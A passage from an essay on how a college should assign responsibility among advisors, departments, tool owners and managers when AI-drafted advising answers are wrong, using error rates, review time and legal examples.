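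In the earlier example of 9,000 drafts a year, 108 wrong answers get past review. With ten advisors, that is about 11 each, even if all of them are equally careful. A rule that punished every error would find each advisor at fault about once a month. Advisors would probably respond by rewriting every draft, which would cancel the time savings, or by keeping quiet about errors they discover. If they kept quiet, the office would lose the information it needs to correct the source and warn other students.

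The department can also prevent some errors with less work than advisors can. Someone in the department might take down the outdated catalog page in ten minutes. If the page affects 45 drafts in a term, advisors spend 90 minutes reviewing them and, at a 60% catch rate, still send out 18 wrong answers. It is more reasonable to hold the department responsible for that error than any of the advisors. But if a draft correctly states the deadline for dropping a course and the student has just written that she is ill, it is more reasonable to hold the advisor responsible, because the advisor could have known about the illness and the department couldn't.

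The college as a whole should answer to the student, as Air Canada had to. The student can't see which office made the mistake and shouldn't have to find out. Within the college, people should be responsible for what they control. The department should answer for its pages, the tool's owner for testing the tool and taking it offline, and whoever sets the reviewers' workload for the time they have. The advisor should answer for her review if she had a fair chance to check the draft. Colorado's definition of meaningful review is a reasonable test of whether she had that chance, even for tools the law doesn't cover. A trained advisor who had the authority to reject the draft and two minutes to open the source, but didn't open it, is responsible for approving the draft. If she had only thirty seconds, the person who set her workload is responsible.

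A college that always compensates students for wrong advice would pay for some errors that were nobody's fault, and some students might claim advice they never got. Checking saved conversations would catch most false claims. The cost is useful because it appears in the budget of the people who decide how many drafts an advisor reviews, and they may never hear about it if the student pays instead.
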